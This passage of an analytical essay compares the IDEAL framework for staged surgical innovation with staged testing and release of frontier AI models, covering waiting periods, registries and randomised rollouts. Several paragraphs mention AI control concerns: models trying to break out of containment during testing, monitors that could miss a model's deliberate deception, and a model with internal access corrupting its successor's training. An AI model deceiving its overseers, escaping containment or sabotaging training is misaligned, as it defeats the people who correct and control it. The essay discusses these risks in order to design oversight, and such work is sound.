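| Preclinical | Does the method do what its inventors intend? | Nobody operates on patients | None | Tests on materials, simulators, cadavers or animals | Researchers have done every feasible study likely to reveal avoidable risks to the first patient |
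| 1. Idea | What is the new treatment, and why do patients need it? | One surgeon or a small team | Fewer than ten | Structured case report | The method works technically, seems safe and might help |
| 2a. Development | Is the method stable enough for others to copy? | A few surgeons, usually at one hospital | A few tens | Small study that follows patients from the start | Surgeons have stopped making deliberate changes |
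| 2b. Exploration | Have surgeons settled the questions that could ruin a trial? | Many surgeons at several hospitals | Usually more than 100 | Joint study across hospitals, or a pilot trial | Surgeons agree on the method, the patients, the comparison and the main outcome, and will accept random assignment |
| 3. Assessment | How does the method compare with current practice? | Many surgeons who meet agreed criteria | Enough for a reliable comparison | Randomised trial where possible | The trial gives valid evidence and identifies late or rare harms to watch for |
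| 4. Long-term study | Do late or rare harms appear, or does use change? | Every surgeon who uses the method | Everyone who has the operation | Registry | Monitoring continues while the method is in use |

In the Development stage, surgeons should report every patient in order and note when and why they changed the technique. Other surgeons can then avoid repeating changes that failed. Hirst and colleagues cite two surgeons who began using a robot to remove the oesophagus. The surgeons published each patient's blood loss, operating time and complications from the first robotic case onwards, and explained why they had turned some patients away.

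Hirst and colleagues also suggest a statistical method called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which helps surgeons notice early that something is wrong. In its simplest form, surgeons keep a running total of the deaths they have had beyond those they expected:

*S* = deaths so far − *p* × *n*

Here *p* is the acceptable death rate and *n* is the number of operations so far. If *p* is 5% and three of the first ten patients die, *S* is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A unit with a true death rate of 5% would do this badly only about 1% of the time, so the surgeons should stop and investigate. The method works best if they decide before they begin what value of *S* will make them stop, because it is easy to find excuses for each death afterwards. An AI developer could keep a similar count of serious incidents, using its previous model to set the expected rate.

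The Exploration stage exists mainly to make a good trial possible. In one study that Hirst and colleagues describe, women with fibroids (non-cancerous growths in the uterus) chose between three treatments at 20 hospitals. Complications and early recovery differed so much between the treatments that doctors could not honestly claim to be undecided about those outcomes. Quality of life at six months was so similar that a trial would have needed an enormous number of women to detect a difference. But a trial could measure how often the problem returned after each treatment, which nobody yet knew.

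Surgeons should run the randomised trial soon after the method becomes stable and before many people use it. If they wait, doctors and patients will already have made up their minds, as happened with keyhole surgery for cervical cancer.

### What the 2019 update added

For the update, Hirst and colleagues surveyed 56 people, including surgeons, statisticians, ethicists, journal editors and representatives of surgical device companies. They added the preclinical stage but did not number it because the studies it covers vary so much. The IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Framework* now lists it as Stage 0.

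They also recommended that surgeons start registries much earlier. The original framework used registries only in the final stage, but starting one with the first patients lets several teams pool what they learn about changes to the technique. Device companies tend to resist this because they often develop similar products at the same time, each testing its own with a small group of doctors, and are reluctant to let competitors see the results. AI companies are in much the same position.

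The update's other main addition was a set of ethical duties for each stage. Fairness matters even in preclinical work, because tests that assume a typical body shape may leave some patients at greater risk. Before a first operation, surgeons should make sure the patient understands what they are agreeing to, deal with conflicts of interest, and discuss the new method properly with the rest of the team. Afterwards, they should report all results, good or bad.

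Patients in the Development stage should be told what happened to the earliest patients, and that nobody can yet measure the risks reliably. Hirst and colleagues want an independent group to monitor results from this stage onwards, especially for dangerous operations. As more hospitals join, surgeons should train and mentor newcomers, and choose patients who represent everyone the operation might help. Once an operation is part of ordinary care, the rules of research ethics no longer apply. Surgeons and companies may then use it on patients for whom there is little evidence, because doing so brings them money or prestige.

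The duty to report failures is probably the hardest to enforce. Hirst and colleagues want surgeons to register every first use of a new operation in a human, because otherwise another surgeon may repeat a harmful mistake. But surgeons may fear that an honest report will lead to a lawsuit. Hirst and colleagues suggest legal protection like that for transport accident investigations, and incentives such as making registration a condition of publication. AI developers have similar fears, so a law that requires them to report incidents might work better if it also limited the use of those reports against them. Developers should still be liable for the harm itself, so that victims can claim compensation.

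### How far surgeons have followed IDEAL

By October 2017, 552 papers had cited IDEAL's main publications. But a surgeon can cite the framework without following it, so McCulloch and colleagues compared random samples of 25 surgical studies from 2000–04 with samples of the same size from 2010–14, after the framework appeared. Some rows below cover surgical studies in general, while others cover only early studies of new operations or only randomised trials.

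| Feature | 2000–04 | 2010–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms for important information | 11 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Researchers collected data as they went, instead of from old records | 15 | 16 |
| Early studies explained changes to the operation | 4 | 4 |
| Trials took account of surgeons' learning curves | 5 | 11 |
| Surgeons checked the quality of the surgery | 0 | 5 |
| Trials built on earlier joint data collection | 5 | 9 |
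| Trials mentioned a pilot study | 2 | 1 |

Surgical research seems to have improved, but these samples are too small to be sure. Even the increase from five to 11 trials that took account of learning curves could be due to chance. The lack of progress in explaining changes to an operation is more worrying, because it concerns the main purpose of the Development stage. In both periods, researchers routinely treated a failure to find a difference as proof that two methods were equally good.

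IDEAL probably contributed little to the improvements. None of the sampled papers cited its recommendations, and many of the later studies must have been under way before most surgeons had heard of them. McCulloch and colleagues, several of whom belong to the IDEAL Collaboration, concede that its contribution was probably minor, though they say uptake has since accelerated.

Surgeons have good career reasons to skip the framework. The quickest way to publish is to describe a series of patients from old records. This is cheap, avoids most of the approvals a planned study needs, is easy to place in a journal, and still counts towards promotion. Trials of operations are difficult to organise and get far less commercial funding than drug trials. Many surgeons also learn little about research methods during training. In most countries, academic surgeons follow a separate career path, so the people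 keenest to try new operations are often not those best able to evaluate them.

Clearer instructions may help a little. *Practical guide to the Idea, Development and Exploration stages* (Pennell, Hirst and colleagues, 2016) offers a tool for working out which stage an operation has reached. But knowing the stage will not stop a surgeon who benefits from skipping one. McCulloch and colleagues think hospitals could let surgeons try a new operation only if they agree to collect and submit data. Journals could also refuse weak studies, and funders could pay for the early stages together with the trial.

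It is also uncertain how many patients IDEAL protects. Hirst and colleagues note that few surgeons have planned their work around it from the start, and call for research on its effects. The new operation for rectal cancer followed the early stages quite closely, which was worthwhile, but nothing stopped hundreds of hospitals from adopting it before anyone had good evidence on recurrence.

### Starting with a mentor

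When an operation spreads beyond its inventors, mentoring can prevent most of the early losses among patients, as it did while three new surgeons in Birmingham learned the arterial switch.

The hospital withdrew help gradually. At first the mentor worked beside the new surgeon for the whole operation. Later the mentor joined for only part of it, or stayed in the room without taking part. Finally the new surgeon operated alone while the mentor remained in the building. According to Mussa and colleagues, each new surgeon took six to 12 months to begin operating independently, and nobody became a mentor until they had been in post at least four years.

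The 22 assisted operations are too few to prove much on their own. A surgeon with no deaths in 22 cases could still have a true death rate of up to about 13%. The new surgeons' full record of 184 operations, including those done after the mentors had stepped back, is stronger evidence. One baby died soon after surgery, which suggests a death rate of no more than about 2.6%.

The new surgeons did not match their senior colleague on every measure. In the simpler cases, the senior surgeon's patients typically spent 94 minutes on the heart-lung machine, while the new surgeons' typical times ranged from 101 to 138 minutes. The new surgeons' patients also typically stayed in intensive care for five days instead of three. But each surgeon's times were steady over the years, with no obvious slow period at the start. Mussa and colleagues suggest that early operations ran smoothly because mentors helped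 choose suitable patients and assisted in surgery.

England has applied the same idea nationally through LAPCO, a training programme in keyhole bowel surgery for established surgeons. A national programme can bring experienced teachers to hospitals that have none, which would have helped many of the surgeons who learned keyhole gallbladder removal from a two-day course.

Mentors can prevent only the mistakes they can see. In the Netherlands, experienced surgeons assisted with each hospital's first five operations for rectal cancer, but the cancer still returned unusually often in the hospitals' early patients. Nobody in the operating room could have known which patients would relapse.

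An AI developer could supervise a new model in a similar way. At first, a person would approve every important action. Then an automatic monitor would watch the model and stop it when necessary, and eventually staff would review only a sample of its work. However, a surgical mentor is better at the operation than the trainee, while the people and older models supervising a new AI model may be less capable than it is, so they could miss a serious mistake or a deliberate deception. Before relaxing the supervision, developers should therefore test whether it works, for example by planting bad actions for the monitor to find.

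### Stages for AI models

Medical researchers have extended staged evaluation to AI. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI tools that help doctors make decisions. These studies are meant to come after laboratory tests of a tool's accuracy and before a large trial of whether it helps patients. A tool that reads scans accurately may still harm patients if doctors trust it too much, or fail to help them if doctors ignore it. A small study in a real clinic can reveal these problems before many patients depend on the tool.

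General-purpose AI developers have begun to use stages too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the company's precautions between research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a news account of the statement, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

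During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their isolated environments. Before staff can use a model more widely, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Staff may then use it with access to the internet and company systems. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and examines the alerts from internal use, and outside parties test its most capable models.

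These reviews seem to have had some effect. OpenAI says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they met its safety standards, and it accepts that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases. But this is the company's own account, and a surgeon is not normally the only judge of whether a new operation is ready for wider use.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced a pilot in which people from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. This resembles the independent oversight that Hirst and colleagues recommend, but it would be a close match only if the assessors could also halt a release, as the safety committee halted enrolment in the cervical cancer trial.

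The table pairs each stage of an AI model's use with its closest counterpart in IDEAL. It also includes two proposals for waiting periods, from Dario Amodei and Anna Wang.

| AI stage | Closest IDEAL stage | Evidence to require before widening use | Practice or proposal in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained testing | Preclinical | The isolation holds, and monitors catch planted bad actions | OpenAI's review before staff use; Wang's fixed testing period |
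| Staff use | Idea and Development | Staff have investigated alerts and recorded each change to the model or its safeguards | OpenAI's review before external release; Amodei's wait before a model helps to build stronger ones |
| Selected partners | Exploration | Different kinds of users report similar results, using agreed measures | Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos |
| Public release | Assessment | A randomised comparison finds the new model no more harmful than the old one | OpenAI's further tests, including tests by outsiders |
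| Long-term monitoring | Long-term study | Records of late and rare harms continue after the model's retirement | OpenAI staff can flag incidents for possible disclosure |

The two differ most in the fourth row. Surgeons are supposed to finish their randomised trial before most patients have the operation, whereas an AI company usually gives a new model to everyone at about the same time. The company could instead give the new model to a randomly chosen share of users and compare them with people still using the old one.

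Such a comparison could be quick. Suppose the old model fails seriously in ten of every million conversations, and the developer wants to know whether the new one fails in 15. The developer would need about eight million conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A service with 100 million conversations a day could collect these in one day by giving the new model to a tenth of its users. By contrast, the trial of keyhole surgery for cervical cancer took nine years to enrol 631 women. The speed helps only with failures that the developer's filters can recognise at once, however, and slow harms would take just as long to appear.

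### Waiting for a date or for evidence

Amodei and Wang would make developers wait for a set time. Amodei proposes perhaps 60 to 90 days in his outline for a law to slow frontier AI development. The wait would apply only to models with significantly greater abilities, and a qualified government agency could make it much longer. He wants to prevent each model from building the next with no human understanding or involvement. Anthropic has voluntarily agreed to try a 14-day wait.

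Wang's rule would block more kinds of use, because it allows only safety testing until the waiting period ends. It would cover a new family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer couldn't avoid the rule by making many small improvements, because they would add up until it had to wait again. In an emergency, an auditor could let the developer use one named version early for a single purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage.

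Under Wang's rule, developers could continue to train a model while testers examined an earlier version of it. Wang considered blocking further training but thought developers would respond by submitting fewer versions for testing. Because training can continue, the wait slows progress less than one might expect. If a developer submits a new version every ten days and each waits 30 days, staff still get a new version every ten days, but each is 30 days old when they get it.

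Forecasts suggest that short waits would not slow AI progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project, whose model of AI progress also underlies the estimates by Gould and Bostock:

| Wait before a model helps with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
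|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a wait of 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

These are middle estimates from a highly uncertain model. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei hoped in an earlier essay to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, and a wait of this length falls far short of that. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

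A waiting period can still help if testers use it well, even if it barely slows the field. But a fixed number of days is a poor substitute for the questions in IDEAL, because the period ends on schedule even if testers have learned nothing. Fourteen days might be plenty to find a common fault in how a model writes code, but far too short to find one that appears only after the model has worked on a project for a month.

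Asking for evidence is difficult because somebody has to judge it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company would like these documents to become safety cases, which are thorough, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls this an "aspirational north star" for now. Lifland's group prefers a limit on the computing power companies use for AI research, partly because disputes over safety judgements seem unavoidable while the science of measuring AI risk is immature.

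A minimum wait and a requirement for evidence probably work best together. The wait keeps a company in a hurry from declaring its tests complete after two days, and the evidence requirement keeps it from widening use as soon as the wait ends if the tests have gone badly or been inconclusive. The company should also say in advance which results would make it stop, as surgeons can do with a running count of deaths. That would leave less to argue about once the company has a product ready to sell.

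### Where the comparison with surgery breaks down

In surgery, the stages get riskier mainly because more patients have the operation. An AI model's risk also depends on what it can reach and what it is allowed to do. OpenAI's staff use new models that have access to company systems, so a model used by only a few hundred researchers could corrupt its successor's training. A member of the public may only ask the model questions in a chat window, where it has no opportunity to do this. Staff use may therefore be riskier than public release, although it comes earlier and involves fewer people.

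Yedidia and Patel would therefore have a company release a model to the public before using it to build a successor. But this would expose the public to a model that staff had hardly used, and internal use has been a good source of early warnings. It seems better to split staff use into two stages. In the first, staff could use the model for ordinary work, with limited access and close monitoring. In the second, which might well come after some public use, they would use it to help build the next model, subject to stricter tests.

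Even contained testing of an AI model is riskier than preclinical testing of an operation. A surgeon who practises on a cadaver cannot harm a patient, but METR warns that merely storing a powerful model's weights may pose an unacceptable risk, because someone could steal them. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities earlier and forecasting a model's abilities before training it. IDEAL starts with a preclinical stage, but a staged plan for AI probably needs an earlier one, in which a developer shows that it can protect and contain the model it intends to train.

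The comparison also fails for long-term follow-up, because developers replace their models so quickly. The main results of the cervical cancer trial were about women's health four and a half years after surgery. A company that releases a model every two months would release 27 in that time, so long-term results for the first might not apply to the latest.

Surgical registries suggest a partial solution. Some record everyone who receives a particular device, while others record everyone with a particular disease, whatever their treatment. Hirst and colleagues consider the second kind scientifically better, though harder to set up and maintain. An AI registry could likewise track a type of harm instead of a model. For example, it could record every serious cyberattack in which attackers used AI, or every suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and note which models were involved and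 when.

A registry of this kind would keep running after a company retired a model or went bankrupt, and it could reveal a slow harm that many models cause in the same way. To show whether newer models were safer, it would also need usage figures that companies usually keep secret.
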